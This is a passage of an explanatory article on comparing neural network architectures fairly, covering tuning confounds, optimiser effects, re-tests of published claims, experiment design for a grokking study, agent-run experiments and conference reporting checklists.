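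The re-test did not clearly refute the claim for the RHN on the third dataset, Enwik8, where networks predict text character by character. The tuned LSTM and RHN tied at 1.30 bits per character, but the RHN's designers had reached 1.27 by training about ten times as long. Melis and colleagues also could not rule out that their set-up favoured LSTMs, though they thought it more likely that the designers had already tuned the RHN well. The dispute matters little in practice now, because Transformers have replaced all three designs in most language modelling.

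### Equal tuning in other fields

A generative adversarial network (GAN) trains one network to produce images and another to tell them apart from real ones. In 2018, Mario Lucic and colleagues compared several GAN variants and found that most reached similar scores with enough tuning and random restarts, and that none consistently beat the original. Most of the variants changed the loss function, so the results cast doubt on claims about the training method more than on claims about architecture.

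*Are We Learning Yet?* (Liao, Taori and colleagues, 2021) reviewed 107 papers on evaluation in machine learning and found the same pattern in many fields. In recommender systems, well-tuned matrix factorisation, an old method, beat newer methods, including neural networks. In metric learning, where networks learn to place similar items close together, architecture was itself the confound, because newer methods often ran on ResNet-50 and older ones on a weaker network. When the architecture, optimiser, augmentation and tuning budget were controlled, the best methods differed only marginally.

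Liao and colleagues list graph networks, which learn from data such as citation links, among the fields where earlier re-tests had found small differences between methods. In 2024, Yuankai Luo and colleagues tuned three classic graph networks and compared them with newer graph Transformers at classifying the nodes of a graph. The classic networks matched or beat the Transformers on 17 of 18 datasets. This leaves little evidence that graph Transformers are generally better at that task, but it does not show whether they are better at other graph tasks.

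A 2021 study by Sharan Narang and colleagues tested many published modifications of the Transformer in one codebase and found that most gave no meaningful improvement. The study largely used one training recipe, so a modification that needed a different learning rate could have failed for that reason. Gated activation functions, which multiply one set of neuron outputs by another, were among the few changes that helped, and many language models now use them.

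### Vision Transformers and published scores

After the first Vision Transformer (ViT), researchers proposed many designs that added pooling, local attention windows or convolutions, and reported higher accuracy on ImageNet. Touvron, Cord and Jégou (2022) pointed out in *DeiT III* that such a design might do better because of what it can compute or only because it is easier to train. They kept the plain ViT and changed its training, starting from the recipe Wightman and colleagues had developed for ResNet-50.

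Touvron and colleagues' training recipe replaced automatically learned augmentation with three simple image changes: removing colour, blurring, and inverting bright pixels. Together, these raised a mid-sized ViT's accuracy from 81.4% to 83.1%. The largest standard model, ViT-H, reached 85.2%, 5.1 points above the best earlier ViT-H trained on the same labelled images at the same resolution. The researchers concluded that a plain ViT closes the gap with newer designs such as Swin and ConvNeXt.

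The newer designs' advantage therefore nearly disappeared. However, the recipe includes LayerScale, a learned multiplier on each block's output, which is a small change to the architecture. The newer designs might also gain from a better recipe, so matching their earlier scores does not prove that the designs are equally good. ResNet-50 and DeiT-S, compared earlier, also ended close together when each had its own recipe.

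Published scores can be much weaker baselines in younger fields. *The Well* is a collection of physics simulations for testing networks that predict how a physical system evolves. *Performance of Neural Operator Baselines on 'The Well' Dataset* (2026) tuned one such network, TFNO, separately for each task. The published error was more than 75 times the tuned error on a fluid-mixing task, 27 times on a model of a planet's atmosphere or ocean, and 22 times on sound scattering. Tuning changed little on several astrophysical tasks.

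The tuned TFNO's error on the mixing task was less than a fiftieth of the published error, so a new design could have cut the published error fifty-fold and still lost to the tuned model. The paper doesn't claim that TFNO is better than its rivals, because the published networks had received little tuning.

### State-space models and linear attention against Transformers

The computation attention requires grows with the square of the sequence length, so researchers have looked for more efficient ways to process long sequences. State-space models such as S4 were an early success on Long Range Arena, a set of six classification tasks with sequences of about 1,000 to 16,000 items. In *Never Train from Scratch*, Amos, Berant and Gupta (2023) suspected that the benchmark's usual training method handicapped Transformers.

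Researchers normally started from random weights and trained on the labels alone. Amos and colleagues first trained each network to fill in hidden parts of the training sequences and then trained it on the labels. They call this self-pretraining because it uses no outside data. The table gives average accuracy.

| Transformer and training | Transformer | S4 | S4's lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original size, random start | 53.7% | 86.1% | 32.4 |
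| Larger, with newer position encoding, random start | 74.3% | 86.1% | 11.8 |
| Larger, both networks self-pretrained | 86.2% | 86.8% | 0.5 |

Almost all of S4's lead over the Transformer came from the Transformer's size, position encoding and training. Self-pretraining still gave large gains when runs with and without it used the same amount of computation, so extra training time does not explain them. The Transformer led on the three tasks with text-like input, and S4 led on the three with images. On a harder version with sequences of 65,536 items, S4 reached 87.1%, while the Transformer required too much computation to run.

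With later state-space models, the debate moved to language modelling, where a careful comparison takes much more compute. *Advancing Intelligent Sequence Modeling* (2025), a survey, lists perplexities of 6.09 for the state-space model Mamba-2, 5.95 for Mamba-2 with a few attention layers, and 6.13 for a Transformer. It warns that the rows in its table come from different papers and are not a controlled comparison. Differences this small could easily come from the training recipes.

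Linear attention replaces comparisons between every pair of items with a fixed-size memory that the network updates at each step. *Linear Attention Architectures* (Cerruti, Rieder and colleagues, 2026) compared ordinary (softmax) attention with four linear designs in language models with about 350 million weights. In short runs with AdamW, softmax attention did best at a learning rate of 0.0003 and the linear designs at about 0.001. With Muon, the best rate was near 0.0003 for all of them.

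If every architecture were trained with AdamW at the same learning rate, a rate of 0.0003 would therefore favour softmax attention and 0.001 would favour the linear designs. Cerruti and colleagues also found that softmax attention was the most sensitive to the learning rate. *Physics of Language Models* (2025) trained a softmax Transformer, two linear-attention designs and Mamba-2 with identical settings "to ensure fairness". Given the learning-rate results, those settings may have favoured some of the architectures.

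Cerruti and colleagues then trained the designs on 15 billion tokens. In a hybrid, every third layer uses softmax attention and the rest are linear. The table gives the final validation loss for six of their nine networks.

| Network | AdamW | Muon |
|---|---|---|
| Kimi Delta Attention, hybrid | 2.328 | 2.273 |
| DeltaNet, hybrid | 2.348 | 2.299 |
| Gated DeltaNet, hybrid | 2.356 | 2.321 |
| DeltaNet, all layers linear | 2.382 | 2.334 |
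| Softmax attention | 2.413 | 2.349 |
| Gated DeltaNet, all layers linear | 2.433 | 2.397 |

Muon gave all nine networks a lower loss than AdamW did, and it helped softmax attention most. The ranking hardly changed, with only one neighbouring pair swapping places, and those two had differed by 0.003 with AdamW. Each figure comes from a single run, so differences of a few thousandths mean little, but the best hybrid led softmax attention by about 0.08 with either optimiser.

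The long AdamW runs of Gated DeltaNet used a learning rate of 0.0003, below the 0.001 that worked best for it in the short runs, so tuning may explain why it did slightly worse than softmax attention under AdamW. Under Muon, where the learning rate was close to the best one, the version with only linear layers still did worse, which makes a real weakness more likely.

The largest comparison of this kind is *Olmo Hybrid* (Merrill, Li and colleagues, 2026). The team took Olmo 3, a Transformer with about 7 billion weights, replaced three of every four attention layers with Gated DeltaNet layers, and trained the result with nearly the same recipe. The hybrid reached Olmo 3's accuracy on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge, with 49% fewer tokens, and the same loss on web text with 35% fewer, but at the end of this stage it was worse at code (17.1% against 19.6%). After a further training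 stage it led in every area the team tracked. That stage used somewhat different data and batches twice as large, so part of the late improvement may come from the recipe.

Merrill and colleagues controlled the settings more strictly in smaller models. They trained Transformers, hybrids and purely linear networks at seven sizes from 60 million to 1 billion weights, with five amounts of data each and identical optimiser settings, and fitted Hoffmann's formula for the loss. When all designs shared the same exponents, the coefficient for data was 83.7 for the hybrid and 94.9 for the Transformer, with confidence intervals that did not overlap. When the exponents were free to vary, the intervals for the coefficients were too wide to separate the designs. At a budget of $10^{22}$ operations, the fit predicts a loss 0.042 lower for the hybrid, with an interval from 0.14 lower to 0.06 higher.

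The hybrid's advantage is fairly convincing in the models the team trained, but how large it would be at larger scales is uncertain. The team did not tune the learning rate separately for the two designs. The shared settings probably hurt the hybrid more than they helped it, because the recipe came from a Transformer and Gated DeltaNet worked best at a higher rate in the smaller models of Cerruti and colleagues.

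Tuning a small hybrid and reusing its learning rate on a larger one would not solve the problem either. Seo and colleagues put Mamba-2 layers into a hybrid with the standard parametrisation and found that the best rate fell from 0.01 at width 256 to 0.001 at width 1,024. With the older Mamba layers, it fell only threefold. At the larger width, keeping the rate at 0.01 raised the loss from 4.34 to 4.58, an increase nearly five times the gap between the best and worst hybrids of Cerruti and colleagues under AdamW. A transferred setting could therefore easily reverse a ranking.

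Some of the Transformer's advantages have also held up. *A Comparative Analysis of Attention versus State-Space Models for In-Context Learning* (2026) tested how wide a network must be to learn a rule from examples in its input. It chose the Transformer's learning rate separately for each seed, using validation data. As a task parameter $R$ rose from 8 to 64, a Transformer of width 10 to 24 was enough, while Mamba-2 needed a width of $R^2$ (4,096 at $R = 64$). At $R = 128$, all three Transformers of width 64 scored between 0.94 and 0.97, while the best Mamba-2 network, 128 times as wide, scored 0.28.

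Doubling the width of that Mamba-2 network lowered its score to 0.19. The wider network can compute anything the narrower one can, so the drop points to a training problem. The paper's theory requires Mamba-2's width to grow only about as fast as $R$, and better training might narrow the gap, but the improvement would have to be enormous to reverse the result.

### Studies that vary the optimiser and the architecture together

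Re-tests usually use one optimiser for all architectures, or one for each architecture. *OmniOpt* (Li, Pan and colleagues, 2026) tested each of 26 optimisers on three vision networks, using CIFAR-100, a set of small images in 100 classes. The third network, CAFormer, combines convolution and attention. The table gives the accuracies for AdamW and for the optimisers that came first on at least one network.

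| Optimiser | ResNet-50 | DeiT-S | CAFormer-S12 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AdamW | 75.56% | 72.15% | 83.60% |
| AdaBelief | 80.53% | 70.66% | 83.56% |
| Muon | 75.25% | 77.38% | 84.43% |
| Adan | 77.08% | 76.33% | 84.89% |

Each network had a different best optimiser. ResNet-50 beat DeiT-S by 3.4 points with AdamW and by 9.9 with AdaBelief, but lost by 2.1 with Muon. The choice of optimiser can therefore reverse the ranking, though DeiT-S led with only two of the 26 tested. The paper's text describes a modest gain for Muon on ResNet-50, but its table shows Muon 0.3 points below AdamW on that network.

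CAFormer's advantage was much more robust. It beat both other networks with 25 of the 26 optimisers, and its worst result among those 25 (77.0%) was still 5.5 points above ResNet-50 with the same optimiser. The exception was AdaGrad, where CAFormer reached only 38.1%.

Li and colleagues trained language models with twelve optimisers, four architectures and two sizes. They tuned each optimiser's settings and kept the rest of the recipe fixed. Muon was worse than AdamW on the Transformer but better on GLA, a linear-attention design. The full ranking of the four architectures changed with some optimisers, but Gated DeltaNet had lower perplexity than the Transformer with all twelve at 340 million weights, and higher perplexity with all twelve at 1 billion. Li and colleagues advise against comparing perplexity across architectures, since their aim was to rank optimisers, but the consistent reversal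 suggests that model size matters more than the optimiser when comparing these two architectures.

The choice of optimiser can also change the results of studying a network's internals. Jha and Reagen (2026), in *Same Architecture, Different Capacity*, widened the MLP blocks of a small Transformer and measured how many directions their internal activity effectively used. They fitted this number as a power of the width. For rare words, the exponent was 0.44 with AdamW and 1.02 with Muon, so doubling the width raised the number by about 36% with AdamW and roughly doubled it with Muon.

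They then cut the attention heads from 12 to 6 without changing the number of weights, which gives each head a higher rank. For rare words, this raised the exponent by 0.31 with AdamW and 0.37 with Muon, but hardly changed it with NorMuon, a variant of Muon. They fitted six exponents, from two measures for each of three groups of words. NorMuon had the highest value for five of them with 12 heads, and Muon had the highest for all six with 6 heads. An experimenter who tested the change only with NorMuon would have concluded that attention rank barely matters for rare words.

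Jha and Reagen conclude that optimisers often affect these exponents more than the architecture does. In 28 of 30 comparisons, the gain from switching optimiser exceeded the change from cutting attention heads. But they compared the largest gain from any alternative optimiser with the effect of a single change to the attention layers, which biases the count towards the optimiser. The exponents describe internal activity, and a higher one does not guarantee better predictions.

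### Advantages that survived tuning

One of the best-controlled examples comes from tables of mixed data, such as customer records. Gorishniy, Rubachev and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking Optimizers for MLPs in Tabular Deep Learning*, trained five MLP-based designs on 17 datasets. For every combination of dataset, design and optimiser, they tuned the network's and optimiser's settings together, then retrained the best configuration with ten seeds. All optimisers had the same tuning budget for a given design and dataset.

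TabM, the strongest design family, trains many MLPs that share most of their weights and combines their predictions. Some versions also use feature embeddings, which turn each number in the input data into a longer list of numbers before the MLP processes it. The table gives the average percentage improvement over a plain MLP trained with AdamW.

| Network | AdamW | AdamW with averaged weights | Muon |
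|---|---|---|---|
| Plain MLP | 0 | 0.66 | 0.32 |
| MLP with feature embeddings | 1.12 | 1.42 | 1.56 |
| TabM without weight sharing | 1.24 | 1.31 | 1.45 |
| TabM | 1.50 | 1.75 | 1.71 |
| TabM with feature embeddings | 2.17 | 2.21 | 2.57 |

Muon raised the average score of all five architectures by 0.21 to 0.44 points, much less than the 2.17 points between the weakest and strongest architectures with AdamW. In 85 comparisons with AdamW, Muon was significantly better in 55, worse in 5 and tied in 25. TabM with feature embeddings came first with each of the three training methods, but the two architectures in the middle, 0.12 points apart, swapped places.

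Gorishniy also led the work that introduced TabM, so the team was not neutral about the designs. But this study's aim was to rank optimisers, and its tuning protocol did not obviously favour TabM. The result is good evidence that TabM's lead comes from its architecture.

Activation functions are harder to compare because the differences between them are usually small. *Learn, Freeze, and Transfer an Activation Function Across Architectures* (2026) proposes a learned activation function and compares it with ten others on four architectures and four datasets. The paper tested the same 15 combinations of learning rate and weight decay for every activation. It ran each combination once for 30 epochs, then retrained the best ones for 100 epochs with five seeds.

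The tuning changed the rankings, but the learned function still had the highest average accuracy in 11 of the 16 combinations. It came second in four and fourth in one. If all eleven functions were equally good, each would come first in about 1.5 of the 16 on average. GELU had the highest accuracy in the three Transformer combinations where the learned function did not. This is reasonable evidence of a modest advantage, though the short single-seed runs may have led to poor settings for some of the functions.

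Theory predicted some of the differences that survived re-testing. Merrill and colleagues proved that, assuming some widely believed conjectures about computation, certain hybrids can solve problems that neither Transformers nor purely linear networks of the same kind can. They tested this on short programs that require a network to follow a series of updates and use the result to look up a stored value. The hybrid stayed almost perfect as the programs grew longer, while the other two got worse. When the team removed the one feature of the linear layers that the proof relies on, the hybrid's accuracy on the hardest version fell to 57%.

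A proof of this kind rules out poor tuning as the explanation for a failure, because no learning rate lets a network compute something its structure cannot express. The proof does not show that the difference matters for ordinary text, and the trained networks may have failed for other reasons at the lengths tested.

### How biased the record is

A re-test that overturns a famous claim makes a more interesting paper than one that confirms it, and researchers may never write up the confirmations. The published record would then exaggerate how often claims fail. If failed claims are $k$ times as likely to reach publication as confirmed ones, then

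$$\text{true odds of failure} = \frac{\text{published odds of failure}}{k}.$$

Suppose six of ten published re-tests overturn the original claim, giving odds of 1.5. If re-tests that overturn a claim are $k = 3$ times as likely to be published as those that confirm it, the odds among all re-tests are 0.5, so a third of the re-tested claims failed. Re-testers also tend to choose claims that look doubtful. If that doubles the odds of failure, the odds for a typical claim are 0.25, or one failure in five. Nobody has measured these factors for architecture comparisons, so the real failure rate is unknown.

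The review by Liao and colleagues can't show how often architecture claims survive re-testing, because it collected papers that analyse problems with evaluation. It does show that reassuring results are sometimes published. Researchers had long feared that years of choosing models by their scores on the same test sets would make those scores misleading, but re-tests on MNIST, CIFAR-10, ImageNet and more than 100 data-science competitions found little or no such effect. Those results were publishable partly because they were unexpected, and a paper confirming that a new network beats an old one by the claimed margin lacks that appeal.

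People who design a network usually know its good settings and have a reason to report that it wins. The favourable results for the learned activation function and for Olmo Hybrid both come from the teams that proposed the designs. Someone re-testing a network may have the opposite motive and tune the old baseline more thoroughly than the new one. Melis and colleagues tried three depths of LSTM but only one of NAS, which gave the older baseline more tuning, though perhaps not deliberately.

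Optimiser benchmarks are less exposed to both pressures, because their main result does not depend on which architecture wins. In the two described here, large gaps between architectures mostly remained after a change of optimiser, as with CAFormer and TabM, but the ranking of more closely matched designs sometimes changed. Two studies are too few to estimate how common each outcome is. For a better estimate, researchers would need to draw published claims at random, re-test each with equal tuning, and publish every result.

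## Designing a matched comparison

A fair re-test takes planning before the first run, because a search can only balance the settings that researchers thought to vary. The grokking comparison between Transformers and MLPs is a good worked example because the networks are small enough for one person to repeat it on one graphics processor (GPU). Manir and Rupa used 10 to 12 GPU-hours for all their experiments, and separating the effect of the architecture from that of the optimiser would take about 40.

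### The question and the list of differences

The question "Do Transformers grok more slowly than MLPs?" doesn't specify a training recipe. Manir and Rupa concluded that architecture is not the main influence on grokking. That claim is about architecture in general, so a comparison that tunes each architecture suits it better than one that uses the same settings for all of them or the customary settings for each.

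Google's tuning guide warns that researchers who try to answer several questions at once may be unable to separate the effects. It treats the optimiser as either the subject of an experiment or a fixed choice. Here the experiment has to study the optimiser as well as the architecture, because fixing one optimiser would not show whether the result holds for the other.

The next step is to list every difference between the two networks and decide what to do about each.

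| Difference in the original study | Transformer | MLP | Treatment in the new design |
|---|---|---|---|
| Optimiser | AdamW | SGD | Train both networks with both |
| Learning rate | 0.001 | 0.03 | Tune for each combination |
| Weight decay | 5.0 | 0.001 | Tune for each combination |
| Gradient clipping | Yes | No | Clip both |
| Number of weights | 3.25 million | 1.15 million | Keep, and state as a limit |
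| Normalisation and shortcuts | Yes | No | Keep as part of the architecture |
| Order of the two numbers | Marked | Lost | Keep as part of the architecture |

The original comparison did not control for the number of weights, which follows from the layer sizes. Widening the MLP from 512 to 877 would give the two networks almost exactly the same number of weights. The design below keeps the original sizes so that its results can be compared with the original ones. It therefore compares these two particular networks and can't isolate the effect of attention.

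### The grid and its cost

Each of the four combinations of network and optimiser gets four learning rates and six strengths of weight decay.

| Optimiser | Learning rate η | Weight decay |
|---|---|---|
| SGD, momentum 0.9 | 0.01, 0.03, 0.1, 0.3 | λ = 0.0001, 0.0002, 0.0005, 0.001, 0.002, 0.005 |
| AdamW | 0.0003, 0.001, 0.003, 0.01 | ηλ = 0.0001, 0.0003, 0.001, 0.003, 0.01, 0.03 |

The SGD grid varies λ because λ mainly determines when weight decay becomes too strong for a network to fit its training data. The MLP's old optimum, 0.001, now lies inside the range. The AdamW grid instead varies the per-step shrinkage, ηλ, because if every learning rate used the same λ values, the combination of η = 0.01 and λ = 30 would remove 30% of every weight at each step. Google recommends redefining the search space when many trials fail in this way. The Transformer's old optimum, a shrinkage of 0.005,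 lay at the edge of its grid, and the new range extends six times higher.

Earlier results also help predict which runs will exceed the time limit. The MLP's delay with SGD was roughly 0.66/(ηλ) steps. At the smallest values in the grid, η = 0.01 and λ = 0.0001, the expected delay is 660,000 steps, which exceeds a limit of 400,000. Only this cell, out of the MLP's 24, should run out of time for this reason.

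With three seeds per cell, the sweep needs 2 × 2 × 4 × 6 × 3 = 288 runs. Retraining the best setting of each combination with 20 fresh seeds adds 80 runs. Manir and Rupa's architecture comparison took about 65 minutes for ten runs, or 6.5 minutes each. At that rate, the sweep would take about 31 GPU-hours and the retraining about 9.

That estimate is probably low, because all ten of those runs grokked. Many runs in the activation experiment were slow or unsuccessful, and the runs there averaged 12 minutes. At that rate, the whole design would take about 74 GPU-hours. Stopping any run that has not fitted its training data by step 60,000, as Manir and Rupa did, would save some of that time.

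If the best setting for a combination lies at the edge of its grid, the researcher widens the grid and searches again. Adding one decay strength takes 12 more runs, or a little over an hour. An optimum next to the edge is acceptable if the value at the edge is clearly worse.

### What the results could mean

Manir and Rupa measured two of the four combinations. The delay was about 27,000 steps for the MLP with SGD and about 51,000 for the Transformer with AdamW. The interpretation of that gap depends on the two combinations they didn't measure, the MLP with AdamW and the Transformer with SGD. The table lists five possible outcomes for those two, in thousands of steps, assuming the measured results hold up. Each ratio is the Transformer's delay divided by the MLP's.

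| MLP, AdamW | Transformer, SGD | Ratio with SGD | Ratio with AdamW | Interpretation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 27 | 51 | 1.9 | 1.9 | The architecture causes the gap |
| 51 | 27 | 1.0 | 1.0 | The optimiser causes the gap |
| 37 | 37 | 1.4 | 1.4 | Each contributes a factor of about 1.4 |
| 100 | 100 | 3.7 | 0.5 | The faster network depends on the optimiser |
| 27 | 27 | 1.0 | 1.9 | Only the Transformer with AdamW is slow |

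Researchers who reported only each network's best result would give a ratio of 1.9 for both the first row and the fourth. In the first row the MLP is faster with either optimiser, while in the fourth it is faster with SGD and slower with AdamW. The interaction separates the two cases. With $d$ for the delay, $T$ for the Transformer and $M$ for the MLP, it is

$$\frac{d_{T,\text{AdamW}}\,/\,d_{M,\text{AdamW}}}{d_{T,\text{SGD}}\,/\,d_{M,\text{SGD}}}.$$

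This equals 1 in the first three rows, 0.14 in the fourth and 1.9 in the fifth.

If the Transformer failed to grok with SGD in all 24 cells, the experiment would show only that no setting in this grid worked within the time limit. Pracher and colleagues got Transformers to grok with SGD on a smaller task, so the experiment would need a longer limit and a wider grid to support a claim that Transformers can't grok this task with SGD.

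### Fresh seeds and the full set of results

The three seeds in the sweep are for choosing a setting, and the 20 fresh seeds are for measuring how well it does. With the standard deviations that Manir and Rupa report, the gap between networks has a standard error of about 17,600 steps with five runs per network and about 8,800 with 20. Their gap of 24,000 steps would then be 2.7 standard errors instead of 1.4. The 5,200-step gap they found with customary settings would need about 80 seeds per network to reach two standard errors.

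Fresh seeds give an unbiased estimate for the chosen setting, but they can't correct a poor choice. The average of three Transformer runs has a standard error of about 22,000 steps, compared with 3,700 for the MLP. A sweep would therefore choose almost at random among the reasonable Transformer settings, which would bias the comparison toward the MLP. Training the best four settings of each combination with five more seeds before choosing would reduce this problem and add 80 runs, or about 9 GPU-hours.

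Each new seed should also use a new split of the number pairs into training and test sets. Manir and Rupa used a single split and chose settings by a delay measured on the test pairs, so the settings may suit those pairs in particular. Using the same split for all four combinations at a given seed makes the comparison paired and more precise.

Interactions are harder to measure than average effects. If the logarithms of the delays vary equally in all four combinations, the interaction has twice the standard error of the architecture's average effect, so measuring it with the same precision takes four times as many runs.

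A claim that two networks perform equally well also needs an equivalence margin chosen in advance. *Layerwise Learning-Rate Scaling in Vision Networks* used a margin of 1.53 points, the standard deviation across fifteen repeats of a single configuration. An effect counted as negligible only if its 90% confidence interval lay entirely within that margin.

The published results should include all 96 cells of the sweep, with the number of runs that grokked and the median delay in each. Readers can then see whether a network does well across a wide range of settings or only at one lucky combination. Google suggests summarizing results with an isolation plot, which shows the best result at each value of one setting after tuning the others. In its example, a ResNet-50 on ImageNet does best with a weight decay of about 0.00005, half the usual value.

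### When a full sweep costs too much

Cost is the most serious practical objection to tuned comparisons. A laboratory that can afford to train a 7-billion-weight model only once can't train it 368 times. This rules out a full grid at the largest sizes, but researchers can still tune by doing most of the search on shorter or smaller runs.

Bolatov and colleagues ran their search trials at a fifth of the full length. Tuning and the full-length final runs together took about 1,400 GPU-hours.

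*Layerwise Learning-Rate Scaling in Vision Networks* tested how reliable short runs are. For each of six networks, it took the best, the worst and a random strategy from a one-epoch trial and trained all three for ten epochs. The three strategies kept the same order in five networks, but the average effect relative to the control went from a gain of 1.9 points to a loss of 2.6, and the effect changed sign in two networks. Short runs are better for choosing between settings than for estimating how large an advantage is.

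Stopping a long run early is riskier than running a complete but shorter schedule. Bolatov and colleagues tested Schedule-Free, an optimiser that averages the weights instead of lowering the learning rate towards the end. On a text task, it had the lowest error at every check from step 7,500 to step 25,500, but the other six optimisers overtook it when their learning rates fell, and it finished last.

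Short runs are poorly suited to studying grokking, because a run that stops before the network generalises gives only a lower bound on the delay. Using a smaller task, such as addition modulo 23, is a better way to save compute, provided that its results carry over to larger moduli.

For large models, researchers can tune at a small size and convert the settings with a transfer rule such as μP or CompleteP. Suppose a laboratory tries 24 settings for each of two architectures. If each trial uses a tenth of the weights and a tenth of the text of a full run, it takes a hundredth of the compute, so all 48 trials take about half the compute of one full run.

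The laboratory should then check the conversion, because a rule can work for one architecture and fail for the other. It could train each full-size network for a fifth of the planned length at the predicted learning rate, at half that rate and at double it. These six runs use as much compute as 1.2 full runs. The two final runs bring the total to about 3.7 full runs, instead of 48. If one network does best at half or double the predicted rate, the rule was wrong for that network and the search has to continue.

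A partial factorial design saves runs when the networks differ in several components. Manir and Rupa's eight-layer MLP differed from their two-layer one in depth, width, shortcuts, normalisation and clipping. Testing every combination of these five factors takes 32 networks. If each factor is coded as +1 or −1 and clipping is set to the product of the other four, 16 networks are enough to estimate the effect of each factor and each interaction between two factors, provided that interactions among three or more are negligible.

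Cutting the number of networks from 16 to eight would mix single effects with two-factor interactions. The original ResNet experiment showed that depth and shortcuts interact strongly, so the smaller design would defeat the purpose. Each of the 16 networks also needs its own weight decay. Testing six strengths with three seeds again requires 288 runs, but the eight-layer runs took about 50 GPU-minutes each, so the total could reach 135 GPU-hours.

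Another way to save compute is to run one seed per cell first and repeat only the promising cells. For the grokking grid, running all 96 cells once and then adding two seeds for the best six cells of each combination would take 144 runs instead of 288. If a network's results vary a lot between seeds, one unlucky run could eliminate its best setting.

### What a single configuration can support

A study that trains each network once with the same recipe can still support the narrower claim that one network did better than the other with that recipe. That may be all a team needs if it has to use that recipe.

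A single successful run can refute a claim that something is impossible, such as that Transformers can't grok without AdamW. A failed run is much weaker evidence for such a claim, because another setting might have worked.

An architecture's win is stronger evidence if the training recipe favours its competitor, as it did for Olmo Hybrid, than if the recipe looks neutral. The size of the lead also matters. Published recipes for ResNet-50 give ImageNet accuracies that differ by about five points, so the recipe could easily explain a two-point lead over an untuned baseline, but a fifteen-point lead would be hard to explain that way.

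Comparisons against an untuned or copied baseline provide the weakest evidence. In *Layerwise Learning-Rate Scaling in Vision Networks*, a strategy beat an untuned ConvNeXt by 3.4 points but lost to a tuned one by 2.4 points. An apparent gain of 9.0 points over accuracies stored in a model library became a loss of 3.9 points against freshly trained baselines. Across 19 models, only about a fifth of a gain over a stored baseline remained after the baselines were retrained, though the paper warns that this fraction may not apply elsewhere.

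### Comparisons run by AI agents

AI agents now design and run many such experiments. The 2026 evidence on whether they treat baselines fairly is mostly indirect. In *Automating ML for Science* (2026), agents tried to improve 20 published baselines from scientific fields. Ten of the original papers had tuned their baseline, seven by systematic search, and the other ten used fixed hyperparameters.

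To measure how much of the improvement came from tuning, the study let the same agent change only hyperparameters, with the same eight GPUs and 12 hours. This version did much worse than the unrestricted agent on every benchmark, so poorly tuned baselines explain only a small part of the agents' gains. The experiment does not show that the rest came from architecture, because the unrestricted agent could change the network and the training recipe together.

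In *AutoResearch-RL* (2026), such changes accumulated over 101 experiments. The agent increased a Transformer's depth from 12 to 14 layers, added normalisation inside the attention layers, raised Muon's learning rate by 40%, cut AdamW's weight decay from 0.1 to 0.04 and replaced a fixed clipping limit with a schedule. The final network beat the human baseline, but that comparison doesn't show what the extra layers contributed.

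Agents also tend to tune too little unless told to. Adding tuning advice to one research agent's instructions improved its scores on seven of nine competitions in *Recovering Wasted Compute in Autoresearch Agents* (2026). The agents' advantage can disappear when the baseline is strong. In *AutoResearch at Production Scale* (2026), a baseline manually tuned for four engineer-weeks reached 3.79% on the target metric, while an agent that could edit only hyperparameters and architecture reached 3.73%.

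Researchers also reuse settings from earlier experiments without rechecking them. *Long-Horizon Autonomous Architecture Research with a Language-Model Agent* (2026) describes an agent that tuned a 5.8-million-weight network on CIFAR-10 and reused the settings for a 22-million-weight network on CIFAR-100. Mixup, which blends pairs of training images, had lowered accuracy by 0.68 points in the small experiment but raised it by 0.77 in the large one. The agent rechecked its earlier decisions only after a person prompted it.

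A control with a matched budget can show where an agent's apparent skill comes from. *When Is an LLM Worth It for Hyperparameter Optimization* (2026) traced a language model's advantage as a tuner to the good default configuration it started from. Ordinary search that started from the same configuration caught up within a few trials and then did better.

Readers often need more than the paper to find such problems. *Winning Reviews, Losing Discovery* (2026) cites an audit by Luo and colleagues that detected flaws in automated research with 53.7% accuracy from the manuscript alone and 81.5% with the files from the research process. Agents often fail to supply those files. In *Into the Unknown* (2026), 128 of 135 agent submissions had inadequate records, such as missing per-seed training logs.

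### Reporting standards

The main conferences now ask authors about tuning, but in different detail. NeurIPS (2026) requires a checklist with every paper and rejects papers without one before review. It asks authors how they chose their hyperparameters, what variation their error bars cover, and whether the whole project used more computation than the reported experiments. Authors may answer "no" if they give a reason, for example that error bars would take too much computation.

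AAAI's (2025) checklist for its January 2026 conference is more specific. Authors must state whether the paper gives the number and range of values tried for each hyperparameter, the rule for choosing the final value, and the number of runs behind each result. IJCAI's *Reproducibility* page for 2026 lists the same item on values tried, but expects it only for the top grade, "convincing", and submitting the form is optional. ACL Rolling Review, which handles papers on language processing, has authors fill in a checklist based partly on the work of Dodge and colleagues.

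None of the NeurIPS, AAAI and IJCAI checklists requires authors to say whether the baseline got as much tuning as the new method. Authors could give the new network 100 trials and the baseline five, report both numbers, and still meet every requirement. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) recommends that researchers tune a baseline with at least as much care and computation as the proposed method and state the budget.

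Until conferences adopt such a rule, readers have to check for themselves:

1. Does the claim need a same-settings, customary-settings or tuned comparison, and which one did the researchers run?
2. Did they retrain the baseline, or copy its score from an older paper?
3. What else differed between the networks, including the optimiser, training length, augmentation, clipping and number of weights?
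4. How many trials did each network get, over what ranges, and did any best value lie at the edge?
5. If the optimisers differ, what per-step shrinkage does each weight decay produce?
6. Did the final scores come from fresh seeds and unused data, and how did the researchers count failed runs?
7. Is the gap larger than the variation between seeds, and does it persist at neighbouring settings?
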